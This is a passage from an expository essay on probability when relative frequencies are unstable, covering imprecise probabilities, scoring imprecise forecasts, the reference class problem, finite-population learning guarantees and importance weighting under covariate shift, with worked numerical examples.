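|---|---|
| The coins alternate | 1/2 |
| First coin, then second, in runs of 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, … tosses | Swings between 4/9 and 1/2 |
| Second coin, then first, in the same runs | Swings between 1/2 and 5/9 |
| The coins alternate in runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … tosses | Swings between 4/9 and 5/9 |

In all four cases, a selection rule that picks out the tosses of one coin gives a frequency of 1/3 or 2/3. The overall frequency varies much less, or not at all.

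Their main theorem states exactly which overall behavior is possible. The convex hull of M contains all weighted averages of the distributions in M. For a set of distributions N, there is a sequence m₁, m₂, … from M such that, with probability one,

cluster points of rₙ = cluster points of (1/n) · Σ mᵢ = N

if and only if N is a non-empty, closed and connected subset of the closed convex hull of M. The first equality holds because the outcomes are independent, so chance deviations average out and the observed frequencies follow the running average of the probabilities.

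With the two coins, N can be any single number or closed interval between 1/3 and 2/3. It can't contain 0.2, because no mixture of the coins gives so few heads. It also can't consist of just 0.4 and 0.6, because the frequency moves in ever smaller steps and has to pass through the values between them. This remains true if both coins must appear infinitely often. But if the probabilities converge, the frequency converges to the same value.

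This model relies on a probability measure over whole sequences, so the circularity objection might seem to apply again. Fröhlich and Williamson respond that the measure expresses which sequences are typical, not how often they occur. They accept that this notion of typicality has some justification but do not give one. Their answer avoids the endless regress but does not explain why a real record should be typical.

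### Imprecise probabilities for a single trial

Walley and Fine (1982), in *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*, place the imprecision in each trial. In their model, a single toss of a coin has only a lower and an upper probability of heads, which describe a physical tendency of the coin. The tosses are independent, and the same lower and upper probability apply to each.

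Fröhlich and Williamson reconstruct this model by considering all sequences of distributions from M at once. The lower probability of an event E is the smallest probability that any of them gives it:

lower P(E) = inf { P(E) under m₁, m₂, … : every mᵢ in M }

With the two coins, all cluster points of the frequency certainly lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Whether the frequency converges depends on the order of the coins, so the event that it converges has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1.

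The model is stationary because starting the record a day later leaves the set of possible sequences unchanged. In an ordinary stationary process, relative frequencies converge with probability one, so a single probability measure could not describe both stationary conditions and unstable frequencies if a physicist observed them together. This puzzle motivated much of Fine's work. But Fröhlich and colleagues find it unclear what an imprecise tendency of a single trial means.

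Fine's later work with Pablo Fierens and Leandro Rêgo changed direction because they worried that a gambler could exploit patterns in how the probabilities vary over time. Suppose a bookmaker knows only that the overall frequency of heads swings between 4/9 and 1/2, and trades tickets that pay 1 krone on heads, selling them for 1/2 krone and buying them for 4/9. A gambler who knows which coin comes next can buy tickets before tosses of the second coin, for an average profit of 1/6 krone, and sell them before tosses of the first, for an average profit of 1/9. In *A Frequentist Understanding of Sets of Measures* (2009), Fierens, Rêgo and Fine therefore looked for differences between subsequences of a finite record. They compared the rules that select subsequences to microscope lenses, with more complex rules revealing more of the underlying set of distributions. Their model also lets each probability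 depend on earlier outcomes.

| Approach | What comes first | Where the imprecision appears |
|---|---|---|
| Von Mises | An endless sequence | Nowhere, because all frequencies have limits |
| Fröhlich and colleagues | An endless sequence | In overall frequencies |
| Fröhlich and Williamson | A sequence of exact distributions | In overall frequencies, subsequences or both |
| Walley and Fine | A set of distributions for each trial | In each trial, and possibly in overall frequencies |
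| Fierens, Rêgo and Fine | A finite record and a set of distributions | In subsequences |

### Estimating instability from a record

Walley and Fine proposed estimating the lower probability of A by the lowest recent value of its relative frequency. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) gives the formula:

estimate after n observations = min { rⱼ(A) : k(n) ≤ j ≤ n }

The starting point k(n) grows without bound, so the estimate gradually excludes the unreliable early frequencies. Let G be the event that the estimate is within a chosen distance of the true lower probability. Walley and Fine proved that the lower probability that G fails, divided by the lower probability that G occurs, approaches zero.

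This is a much weaker guarantee than a high probability of success. With the two coins, the lower probabilities of success and failure both approach zero. If every toss uses the first coin, the estimate almost certainly succeeds, but if every toss uses the second, the frequency stays near 2/3 and the estimate almost certainly misses the true lower probability of 1/3. The theorem shows only that the lower probability of failure shrinks faster than that of success.

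Fröhlich and Williamson give a negative result about this estimator, but argue that it does not justify pessimism about estimation. An example shows one way the estimator can fail. Let k(n) be the square root of n, and suppose each new block of ones or zeros extends the record from N observations to N³. At the end of a block of ones, the estimator uses only the frequencies from observation N^1.5 onward, and by then the frequency was already close to 1. Its estimate is therefore close to 1, although the true lower probability is 0. For any k(n) chosen in advance, some sequence has blocks that grow fast enough to cause this error.

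The same k(n) works well for the doubling blocks. After a million observations, it reaches back to observation 1,000, which covers about ten blocks. An analyst can therefore estimate the range if they have reason to believe that each swing multiplies the length of the record by no more than some fixed factor, though the record alone can't justify that belief.

Chance variation between subsequences can look like a difference in probability. Cozman and Chrisman proposed taking the lowest relative frequency among many subsequences. Suppose an analyst divides 10,000 tosses of one fair coin into 100 groups of 100. The share of heads in each group has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the lowest share will typically be about 37% and the highest about 63%. Without allowing for chance, the analyst would infer a wide range of probabilities, although the coin has only one. The analyst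 needs to compare the spread with what chance would produce, as in Lexis's test, or use longer subsequences and fewer rules for selecting them.

### Finite records, order and worst cases

A finite record cannot refute a claim about cluster points, just as it cannot refute a claim about a limit. Fröhlich and colleagues acknowledge this objection and say that the theory needs assumptions about selection rules to support conclusions from finite data. For example, one could assume that the instability persists in every selected subsequence, or that frequencies converge within each subsequence but to different values.

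The theory can also be hard to apply to records of realistic length. Suppose the sequence that swings between 0.1 and 0.7 has a frequency of 0.1 after 100 days. The frequency reaches 0.7 on day 300, 0.1 on day 2,100 and 0.7 again on day 6,300, but it does not return to 0.1 until day 44,100, more than 120 years after the start. Fifty years of daily data would end partway through this final decline, and an analyst could reasonably mistake it for a trend.

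Limits also depend on the order of the observations. The two-coin table could describe patients at two hospitals with complication rates of 1/3 and 2/3. If a researcher merges two infinite lists of patients by alternating between the hospitals, the overall frequency converges to 1/2. Merging the same lists in other ways can produce a different limit or no limit. Measurements from one sensor have a natural order in time, but when a prediction rule is used for patients in many places, those patients have no single natural order. The share of complications in a finite group is easier to interpret because it is the same in any order.

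Upper and lower probabilities can also discard information that a decision-maker needs. In the sequence of doubling blocks, the outcome changes only at the start of a new block, so someone who always predicts the previous outcome makes only 9 mistakes in the first 1,022 predictions. Yet someone who relies on the range from 1/3 to 2/3 would refuse to bet on a one at even odds, even in the middle of a block of a million ones. A sequence can therefore be predictable even when its relative frequencies have no limit. In 1970, Fine argued that stable frequencies in finite sequences are a consequence of randomness, and that sequences with unstable frequencies have low complexity, meaning that a short computer program can generate them, as is true of the doubling blocks.

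Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, avoids limits by judging predictions on finite sets of events. He calls predictions p₁, …, p_d calibrated on a set if

Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if event i occurs and 0 if it does not, so the predictions add up to the number of events that occur. For imprecise predictions he uses a weaker criterion, but a forecast of "between 0 and 1" for every event always meets it. A useful test of imprecise forecasts therefore has to penalize vagueness as well as error.

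### Scoring imprecise forecasts

For precise forecasts, a proper scoring rule gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. One example is the squared error. If a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Lower scores are better, and reporting q = p gives the lowest expected score. A forecaster who thinks the probability is between 50% and 70% has no single expected score to minimize, since one report may be better if p is 50% and another if p is 70%. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) describes several theorems showing that no ordinary scoring rule can make honesty the single best policy for every imprecise forecast.

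One response is to score forecasts on two kinds of error: supporting bets that turn out to be bad, and failing to support bets that turn out to be good. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, proposes scores that average the two. The forecast "between 0 and 1" supports almost no bets, so it avoids the first error but often makes the second.

*Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) scores a forecast by the decisions it leads to. The forecast is a set of probability distributions, and the user chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set. The score is the loss the user then incurs. To judge a forecast over many cases, the paper takes its highest expected score over the distributions in the data model.

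Suppose the probability of rain is between 20% and 30%. A walker who carries an umbrella has a loss of 1 whatever the weather, and a walker who goes without has a loss of 4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Going without has a worst-case expected loss of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the walker takes the umbrella. A precise forecast of 30% leads to the same decision and score, so reporting the full range does not improve the score. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that every loss function has this problem for at least some sets of distributions.

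They also show that, under certain conditions, the precise forecast that can replace the set is the distribution in the convex hull that makes the user's problem hardest. If the loss is squared error and the range is 20% to 30%, this forecast is 30%, the value closest to an even chance. If the range is 20% to 70%, it is 50%.

Imprecise forecasts become more useful when people with different losses rely on the same forecast. Suppose a farmer loses 1 by watering a field, and loses 1.3 by leaving it unwatered if no rain falls. In the worst case for leaving it, a 20% chance of rain, the expected loss is 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, so a farmer who receives the whole range waters the field. The range from 20% to 30% therefore leads the walker to take the umbrella and the farmer to water the field. No precise forecast can do both, because it would have to be above 25% for the walker and below about 23% for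 the farmer. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for any constant forecast that differs from the true set, there is some loss function for which the true set scores better.

Singh and colleagues also include the user, but they allow for users who do not prepare for the worst case and might, for example, average the distributions in the set. If the forecaster knows that the walker always prepares for the worst, "30%" and "20% to 30%" earn the same score. Singh and colleagues therefore have the user tell the forecaster only how likely each way of combining the distributions is, so the forecaster doesn't know which one will determine the score. They prove that a suitable random choice makes an honest report of the whole set strictly best. This requires a user who can state such preferences in advance, which may be difficult for a public weather forecast with millions of users.

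### Calibration as insurance

A good score does not mean that users can trust a forecast's account of its own uncertainty. Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration through an imaginary insurance contract. The forecaster covers the loss S that a user incurs by following the forecast, and charges the highest expected loss according to the forecast itself. The forecast is calibrated if

sup { E_P[S − price] : P in the data model } = 0

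so that the price covers the expected loss under every distribution in the model and exactly equals it in the worst case. An analyst can also require this separately for each group of cases, such as all days on which the forecast leads people to take an umbrella.

For precise probabilities, the forecast with the best score is also calibrated. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for imprecise probabilities it may not be. Suppose a region has two kinds of weather period. In mixed periods, half the mornings are cloudy, and it rains after 50% of cloudy mornings and 10% of clear ones. In clear periods, every morning is clear, and it rains after 20% of them. The forecaster can't tell which kind of period it is, and forecasts are scored by squared error. The forecast for cloudy mornings is 50%, so the forecaster only has to choose a forecast for clear mornings.

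| | Forecast of 10% on clear mornings | Forecast of 10–20% on clear mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Number that a worst-case user acts on | 10% | 20% |
| Price of insurance on a clear morning | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Expected loss on a clear morning, mixed period | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Expected loss on a clear morning, clear period | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Expected loss over all days, worse period | 0.17 | 0.175 |

The precise forecast has the lowest possible worst-case loss, 0.17, but in a clear period its price of 0.09 covers only about half of the expected loss. The imprecise forecast, which comes from applying Bayes' rule to each period's distribution separately, has a slightly higher worst-case loss of 0.175, and its price covers the expected loss in both kinds of period. The precise forecast suits a user who only wants the smallest worst-case loss, but a user who has to set money aside for losses would be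 safer with the imprecise one.

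## Is there a true distribution at all?

Höltgen and Williamson doubt that there is a true distribution, at least for predictions about people, and argue that researchers should not assume one even as an idealization. They say the supposed distribution depends on which people count as the population, which years it covers and which attributes someone chose to record.

### One borrower, several probabilities

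Suppose a lender wants to know the probability that a particular borrower will default. The default rate is 5% among all its borrowers, 7% among those her age, 3% among those in her town, and 9% among those her age in her town. All four figures are correct, and nothing in the data makes one of them her probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *Reviving Frequentism*, Hubert (2020) describes a version by the logician John Venn, who considered the chance that a 50-year-old man called John Smith would live to 61.

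Using every recorded attribute is a poor remedy because the classes become tiny. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have about a million combinations, so a million borrowers would average about one per combination. In a class of one, the frequency of default is either 0% or 100%.

In an example from Höltgen and Williamson, only three among millions of borrowers share a certain profile, with a very high income and otherwise favorable attributes, and two of them default. If the true distribution consists of the actual frequencies in the whole population, past and future, the true probability of default for this profile is 2/3. One more borrower with the same profile would change it to 1/2 or 3/4.

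No sensible lender would use this number. Suppose two of the people have already defaulted and the third is a new applicant who will repay. The "true" 67% is then a much worse forecast for the applicant than the 5% or so that a lender would estimate from the general pattern of incomes and defaults.

A defender of true distributions can reply that 2/3 was never the true probability. If each borrower has an independent 5% risk of default, the probability that two or more out of three will default is 0.7%. Among 10,000 profiles with three borrowers each, about 70 would have two or more defaults by chance. This reply is consistent, but the defender can no longer define the distribution by something countable. The 5% is no longer the share of any actual group, so the defender must explain what would make 5% right and 6% wrong.

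Höltgen and Williamson argue that quantum mechanics does not establish a true distribution, because it is compatible with a deterministic world. Even if the world is indeterministic, tiny differences in conditions could put the quantum probability of heads above 50% for one toss and below 50% for the next. Nobody could calculate such probabilities for a coin toss, let alone for whether a borrower will repay a loan.

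### One year of data or four

The choice of period can matter as much as the choice of attributes. Höltgen and Williamson trained pairs of models to predict incomes in the four largest US states, one on census data for 2017 and the other on data for 2014 to 2017. For about 10% of people in the 2018 data, the predictions of the two best-tuned models differed by at least 10%. The two models were about equally accurate, so accuracy was no reason to prefer either prediction for a given person.

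The disagreement between the models is weaker evidence against a true distribution than it may seem. It was larger in smaller states and for models that draw finer distinctions, which is the pattern ordinary estimation error would produce if both models were approximating one distribution. Training pairs of models on different random halves of the same data would show how much models disagree when the period doesn't change.

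In *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), which Höltgen and Williamson criticize, Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert propose a way to settle such disagreements. If two models disagree about many people, those people's outcomes can show that at least one model is wrong. Suppose one model gives 10,000 people an average default risk of 20%, and the other gives each of them a higher risk, 32% on average. If 26% of them default, both models are off by 6 points on average, and correcting both brings them closer together. Repeating this eventually makes the models agree about almost everyone.

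Höltgen and Williamson object that the method assumes an endless supply of people from one fixed distribution, and that it cannot keep improving predictions for someone whose profile is unique. They are right that agreement between two models does not make either true. The method is still useful for large groups, because it turns a dispute about individual probabilities into a question we can settle by counting defaults.

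### A guarantee from counting

Learning can work even if there is no true distribution. Höltgen and Williamson show that a finite population, meaning the actual cases that a rule is meant for, is enough to derive the usual kind of guarantee. They regard true conditional distributions as a finer-grained version of the abstract "average man" that Quetelet used to explain steady crime rates.

The guarantee comes from counting the ways to split a population into training cases and remaining cases. If a population has 20 cases and a rule is wrong about 10 of them, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 training cases. The training set contains fewer than three or more than seven of the errors in only 4,252 of these, or 2.3%. In the rest, the training error is within 20 percentage points of the 50% error in the population. These counts are the same whether or not anyone draws the cases at random.

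A learner chooses its rule after seeing the training cases, so a useful bound has to hold for every candidate rule at once, and it depends on how varied the candidates are. The usual measure of this variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the candidate rules can sort into two classes in every possible way. For example, rules that compare a weighted sum of nine attributes with a threshold have a VC dimension of 10.

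Höltgen and Williamson adapt a proof by Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory:

1. Take l training cases and imagine choosing l test cases from the rest. If a rule's training error is more than ε below or above its error on all the remaining cases, then for at least half of the possible test sets it is also more than ε/2 away from the test error.
2. On these 2l cases, rules with VC dimension h can produce fewer than about 1.5·(2l)^h / h! different patterns of right and wrong answers.
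3. For each pattern, only a tiny share of the ways to divide the 2l cases in half puts many more errors in one half than in the other.

Multiplying the number of patterns by this tiny share gives the result. If at least as many cases remain as were used for training, then

share of bad splits < 9 · (2l)^h / h! · exp(−ε²l / 4)

A split is bad if the training error and the error on the remaining cases differ by more than ε for at least one candidate rule. The table shows the bound for a VC dimension of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1 (10 percentage points).

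| Training cases | Upper bound on the share of bad splits |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 40,000 | 0.99 |
| 50,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A share cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at 10,000 cases and almost uninformative at 40,000. At 50,000, at most about one split in eight billion is bad. Even so, 10,000 cases may be enough, because bounds of this kind are very loose. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for draws without replacement, and for a single rule fixed in advance it gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 random cases.

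Vapnik's original bound, which assumes a true distribution, has almost the same form, so this part of learning theory loses very little by dropping that assumption. The finite version also describes something people can eventually check, because the remaining cases are real.

### Past and future are one split

The theorem shows that nearly all splits are harmless, but a lender that trains on past loans and predicts future ones has only one split, the split by date. With 50,000 past and 50,000 future cases, the number of possible splits has more than 30,000 digits. One eight-billionth of that number still has more than 30,000 digits, and the theorem doesn't rule out that the split by date is a bad one. For example, the split by date is bad if a hospital starts using new scanners just after the last training case and they raise a model's error by more than 10 points.

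The theorem does apply when someone chooses the training cases at random. Suppose an archive contains 100,000 scans, and a computer picks 50,000 of them at random for doctors to label. Every split is then equally likely, so the share of bad splits is also the probability of getting one. The guarantee covers the unlabeled half of the archive but not next year's scans. It holds even if the scanners changed while the archive was being collected, because both halves contain scans from every year.

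Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that without some assumptions about the future, nobody can say how good predictions will be in absolute terms. Their framework therefore does without a true distribution but leaves the problem of drift unchanged.

### The error of one particular sample

For averages, there is an exact formula for the error of a single sample, whether or not anyone drew it at random. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derives it for a population of N members. Let G be the quantity of interest, and let R be 1 for the l members in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The average of R over the population is f = l/N. The average of R·G is f times the sample mean, because only members of the sample contribute to it. The covariance of R and G across the population is therefore

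Cov(R, G) = f · (sample mean) − f · (population mean)

The covariance also equals ρ·σ_R·σ, where ρ is the correlation between R and G, σ is the standard deviation of G, and σ_R = √(f(1 − f)) is that of R. Dividing both expressions by f gives

sample mean − population mean = ρ · √((N − l) / l) · σ

If people with high values are more likely to be in the sample, ρ is positive and the sample mean is too high. The formula follows from algebra alone, with no assumptions about probability.

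Even a very small correlation can cause a large error. Suppose a population of one million is evenly split on a proposal, so σ = 0.5, and 10,000 people answer a survey. If 1.05% of supporters and 0.95% of opponents answer, ρ is about 0.005. The error is then 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 0.025, so the survey estimate is 52.5% support instead of 50%. A simple random sample of the same size would have a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, one fifth of this error. The usual 95% interval, from 51.5% to 53.5%, does not contain the true value.

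The error, measured in standard errors of a simple random sample, is always ρ·√(N − 1), so it grows with the population even if the sample stays the same share of it. The table shows this for a 1% sample with the same response rates as above.

| Population | Sample | Actual error (points) | Standard error of a random sample (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
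| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 50 |

Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. The 10,000 answers in the example above also have an effective sample size of about 400, because this size depends on the correlation and the share of the population in the sample, and hardly at all on the number of answers. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) similarly concludes that more data is a very inefficient remedy for poor sampling when making predictions in complex social systems.

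We cannot estimate ρ from the sample alone, since R is 1 for everyone in it. As *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) explains, estimating it requires the population average from another source. *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes how researchers did this by comparing surveys about COVID-19 vaccination with official CDC figures. Meng suggests using correlations from one election to judge how far off the polls for the next might be, which works only if people's willingness to answer stays similar.

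The same formula can describe drift. Let the sample be all past cases, and let G be 1 if a model gets a case wrong. In the hospital example, the error rose from 8% to 15% after the new scanners arrived. With equally many cases before and after, the overall error is 11.5%, and ρ is about −0.11. This describes drift as a correlation between a case's date and the model's mistakes, without assuming that each year has its own distribution. But nobody can calculate the correlation until the later outcomes are known, so the formula doesn't help predict drift.

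### Models that pass their tests

Statisticians who work with true distributions usually do not claim to have observed one. Spanos (2013), in *A frequentist interpretation of probability for model-based inductive inference*, defends their practice by starting from a statistical model. The analyst lists the model's assumptions, such as independence and a constant probability, and tests whether the data look like a "truly typical" product of a process that meets them. If they do not, the analyst changes the model, and draws conclusions only from a model that passes.

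For example, an analyst could detect the odd-and-even rule by counting runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same outcome. If an event has a constant probability of 0.5 on independent days, 100 days should contain about 50 runs, give or take 5. If the probability is 0.2 on odd days and 0.8 on even days, the outcome changes from one day to the next 68% of the time, which gives about 68 runs. The analyst would reject the constant-probability model and might try one with separate probabilities for odd and even days. Spanos requires only that some features of the process stay constant, as those two probabilities do, so his approach can handle trends, cycles and dependent data.

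Spanos argues that these tests also answer the objection that a frequentist definition of probability is circular. The law of large numbers is a mathematical theorem, and the tests connect it to the data. A model that passes them can be used to assign a probability to a single event, such as heads on the next toss, although von Mises considered such probabilities meaningless.

A fully specified model can also give sharper answers than a general bound. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 27% on the probability that the share of heads differs from half by 10 percentage points or more. The exact probability, from the binomial distribution, is 5.7%. Spanos makes this comparison too, using a normal approximation that gives 4.6%.

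The tests are good evidence about the record, but they can't show that the same features will stay constant next year or that an individual has the probability in the model. Suppose 5% of borrowers are certain to default, the rest are certain to repay, and they arrive in random order. The record would pass every test for a constant 5% risk, although no borrower has a 5% risk. A lender can use the model to decide how much money to set aside for losses, but would be wrong to tell each applicant that their true risk is 5%.

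Spanos also writes that a phenomenon with no stable relative frequencies is "beyond the scope of statistical modeling". Proponents of theories of unstable frequencies reject this limit. His defense therefore applies only to phenomena that already have some stability.

### Probabilities from physics

Hubert tries to explain where stable frequencies come from. A coin that turns exactly 20 times in the air lands on the other side if it spins 2.5% faster, because it then makes another half turn. So as the speed and spin vary, the result alternates between heads and tails in thin bands of about equal size. Unless someone controls the toss very precisely, about half of a long series will be heads.

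Hubert's theory, typicality frequentism, extends this kind of reasoning to the whole universe. An outcome is typical if almost all possible initial conditions of the universe lead to it under the laws of physics. Hubert defines the probability of heads as the long-run frequency that is typical in this sense. "Almost all" requires a way to measure sets of initial conditions, but the measure only has to distinguish very large sets from very small ones, and many measures agree on which sets are very large and which are very small.

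The theory also gives an answer to the reference class problem. The right class for a series of tosses is the longer series that the same physical process would produce, in chronological order. An ordering that makes the frequency wander is possible but not typical.

This works well for coins, dice and roulette wheels, whose physics people understand, but nobody can derive the default rate of borrowers from the initial conditions of the universe. Hubert admits that getting precise predictions from physics is mostly impossible for sufficiently complex systems, and he leaves the probabilities of single events, and perhaps those outside physics, to other theories. Even if physics determines the outcome of every loan, the default rate could just as well keep changing with the economy. Typicality explains stable frequencies where they exist, but it gives no reason to expect a stable default rate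 among borrowers.

### When the order is irrelevant

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a way to use i.i.d. models without believing in true probabilities. He thought of a probability as a person's degree of belief, and he started from the judgment that a sequence is exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same outcomes is equally probable. For example, a lender who judges ten loans exchangeable considers it as probable that only the first two borrowers default as that only the last two do.

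De Finetti's theorem says that if an endless sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is exchangeable, its probabilities must have the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k) dμ(p)

where k is the number of times the event occurs in the first n observations. The person reasons exactly as if the outcomes were i.i.d. with an unknown probability p, and as if μ described their uncertainty about p. The unknown "true" probability is then a consequence of a judgment about order, and it need not be a feature of the world.

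The earlier rule, in which a fair coin chooses a probability of 0.2 or 0.8 for all days, has this form. If the event occurs on the first day, the chance that the coin chose 0.8 rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability of the event on the second day rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. This dependence between days lets a person learn from exchangeable outcomes.

The theorem applies only to infinite sequences. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and someone draws both. Red then black is as probable as black then red, so the draws are exchangeable, but two reds are impossible. In any mixture of i.i.d. sequences where red has an overall probability of 1/2, two reds have a probability of at least 1/4, so no such mixture can describe these draws. For a small sample from a large population, though, a mixture of i.i.d. sequences is a close approximation.

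Exchangeability also turns Höltgen and Williamson's count of splits into a probability, because it makes every split equally probable. They regard it as an additional assumption. The assumption is easy to justify for a sample that a computer draws at random. For past and future loans, it means that dates carry no information, which people who worry about drift dispute. An analyst who knows that a hospital has bought new scanners has a good reason not to treat old and new scans as exchangeable. It is more reasonable to treat scans from the same machine as exchangeable with one another, but that gives one unknown p per machine and no information about the next machine.

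The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a judgment of exchangeability is correct. Someone who judges the outcomes exchangeable is certain that their relative frequency will settle, but if the outcomes follow the doubling blocks, it will keep swinging.

### What a machine could learn

*Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* (Kim, 2024) proves that, under some basic assumptions, a machine can learn a true probability if and only if it can observe that probability directly. This roughly means calculating it as a frequency in a population the machine has been given. The observations may depend on each other, but learning still requires some form of identical distribution.

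Kim's later paper with Jinho Kang, *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, leaves open whether true probabilities exist. It argues that deriving a true probability from the i.i.d. assumption is circular, because the assumption already contains what the derivation is supposed to establish. This is correct about the existence of a fixed probability but not about its value, since the i.i.d. assumption is equally compatible with a default rate of 5% and one of 15%. If 500 out of 10,000 borrowers default, 5% is almost certainly closer.

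The paper's example of a true probability that a machine can learn is the probability of a sentence in a finite, idealized collection of natural language. The paper suggests that this may be a clue to why language models succeed without i.i.d. data. The probability has a definite meaning because the collection is finite, like Höltgen and Williamson's populations. But people keep writing new sentences, and whether older text is a good guide to them again depends on drift.

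### Where the idealization is useful

Even if no true distribution exists, the idea of one might be a useful fiction, like a surface without friction. Höltgen and Williamson explain why the fiction works for gambling devices by quoting the philosopher Michael Strevens, who says that gambling probabilities seem objective because they remain stable when people learn more. Learning the croupier's age or the day of the week does not change the 1 in 37 chance of a number on a European roulette wheel. Very precise information can change it, and Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used such information to beat casinos at roulette.

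A borrower's risk changes with almost every attribute that the lender takes into account, so a "true" risk is a poorer idealization for loans than for roulette. Some facts about people, such as the sex ratio at birth, are closer to roulette, judging by Lexis's data. Treating that ratio as a fixed probability over a few years probably wouldn't mislead anyone.

Höltgen and Williamson object to the fiction of a true distribution mainly because of how people misuse it. Austria's public employment service defended a model for allocating job training by saying that the model's predictions follow "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". This makes the model sound objective and hides the choice of time period and attributes. With other reasonable choices, an equally accurate model could have given the same person quite different chances.

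They make a similar point about fairness. Some theoretical work starts from the best possible predictor under the true distribution, so any fairness requirement that changes its predictions can only make it less accurate. In practice, fairer models are often just as accurate. Höltgen and Nuria Oliver (2025) compared models with and without a protected attribute on three large datasets. Leaving the attribute out reduced disparate impact, a measure of unequal treatment between groups, by 15% to 80% and hardly affected accuracy.

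These are good reasons to be careful, but not evidence that true distributions do not exist. Even if there were a best possible predictor, a trained model would usually fall short of it, so a fairer model could be as accurate as the trained one. An employment service could also believe in true probabilities and admit that its model estimates them badly.

The finite-population view has a practical advantage because it requires people to say which cases a prediction is for. The claim "This model estimates the true risk of default" doesn't specify a group of loans or a date. A lender using the finite-population view would instead say, "This model should be wrong about at most 10% of the loans we make next year," and could later check whether that was right.

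## Learning when the change is limited

A lender that promises to be wrong about at most 10% of next year's loans has to assume something about how next year can differ from the past. If anything could happen, old loans would be no guide. Methods for learning from changing data therefore assume a limit on the change, for instance that only the mix of borrowers changes, or that the distribution moves only slightly with each new loan. A stricter limit gives a better guarantee but is less likely to hold.

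### Reweighting old cases

Under covariate shift, a rule's expected loss e(x) on cases with input x is the same in the old and new data, so only the mix of inputs matters:

new expected loss = Σ P_new(x) · e(x) = Σ P_old(x) · w(x) · e(x), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

The last sum is an average over the old distribution, so an analyst can estimate the new loss by multiplying each old case's loss by w(x) and averaging the results. A developer can also train a model on the weighted losses. This method, called importance weighting, requires that every kind of case in the new data also occur in the old data, since otherwise w(x) involves a division by zero.

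In the hospital example, younger patients fell from 80% to 50% of the total. A younger patient's weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and an older patient's is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the model is wrong on 5% of younger and 20% of older patients, the weighted error is 0.8 × 0.625 × 5 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20 = 12.5%. This is the model's error on the new mix, and the hospital can calculate it without any new diagnoses.

With many inputs, the analyst can get the weights from a classifier that distinguishes old cases from new ones, as in adversarial validation. If the two groups are the same size and the classifier gives a case an 80% probability of being new, that case's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

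Weighting makes estimates noisier because a few cases with large weights can dominate the average. If all losses have the same variance σ², the weighted average has a variance of σ² · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². An unweighted average of n cases has a variance of σ²/n, so the weighted cases are worth

effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

The table shows the effective size of 1,000 old cases when half the new patients are older.

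| Older patients in the old data | Weight of an older patient | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 640 |
| 5% | 10 | 190 |
| 1% | 50 | 40 |

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, use an error bound in which the possible gap between weighted training error and true error on new cases grows with one over the square root of the effective share of the sample. At a share of 4%, the gap can be five times as large as without weighting. They also prove that, in large samples, adding inputs can never raise this share. If ten independent characteristics each reduced it to 64%, the combined share would be 0.64¹⁰, or 1.2%, and 10,000 cases would have an effective sample size of about 115.

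One remedy is to weight by fewer variables. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) learns a small set of features, then computes the weights from them. On six synthetic and real datasets, it had the highest average accuracy of four variants of the method. It works only if the learned features keep the information that matters for the outcome.

Another remedy is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. In the last row of the table, λ = 0.5 increases the effective sample size from 40 to about 600, but reduces older patients' share of the total weight from 50% to 9%. The best λ depends on the size of the shift, the noise and how well the model fits, so *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) combines models trained with several values. When the model can express the true relation, the method gives nearly all the averaging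 weight to the model trained without importance weights. This fits the older result in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that importance weighting helps only when the model is too simple.

Large neural networks are rarely too simple. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that weights affected a network's predictions on CIFAR-10 images early in training, but that the effect faded. A likely reason is that a network flexible enough to get every training case right will do so whatever the weights are.

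### When the mix is not the only change

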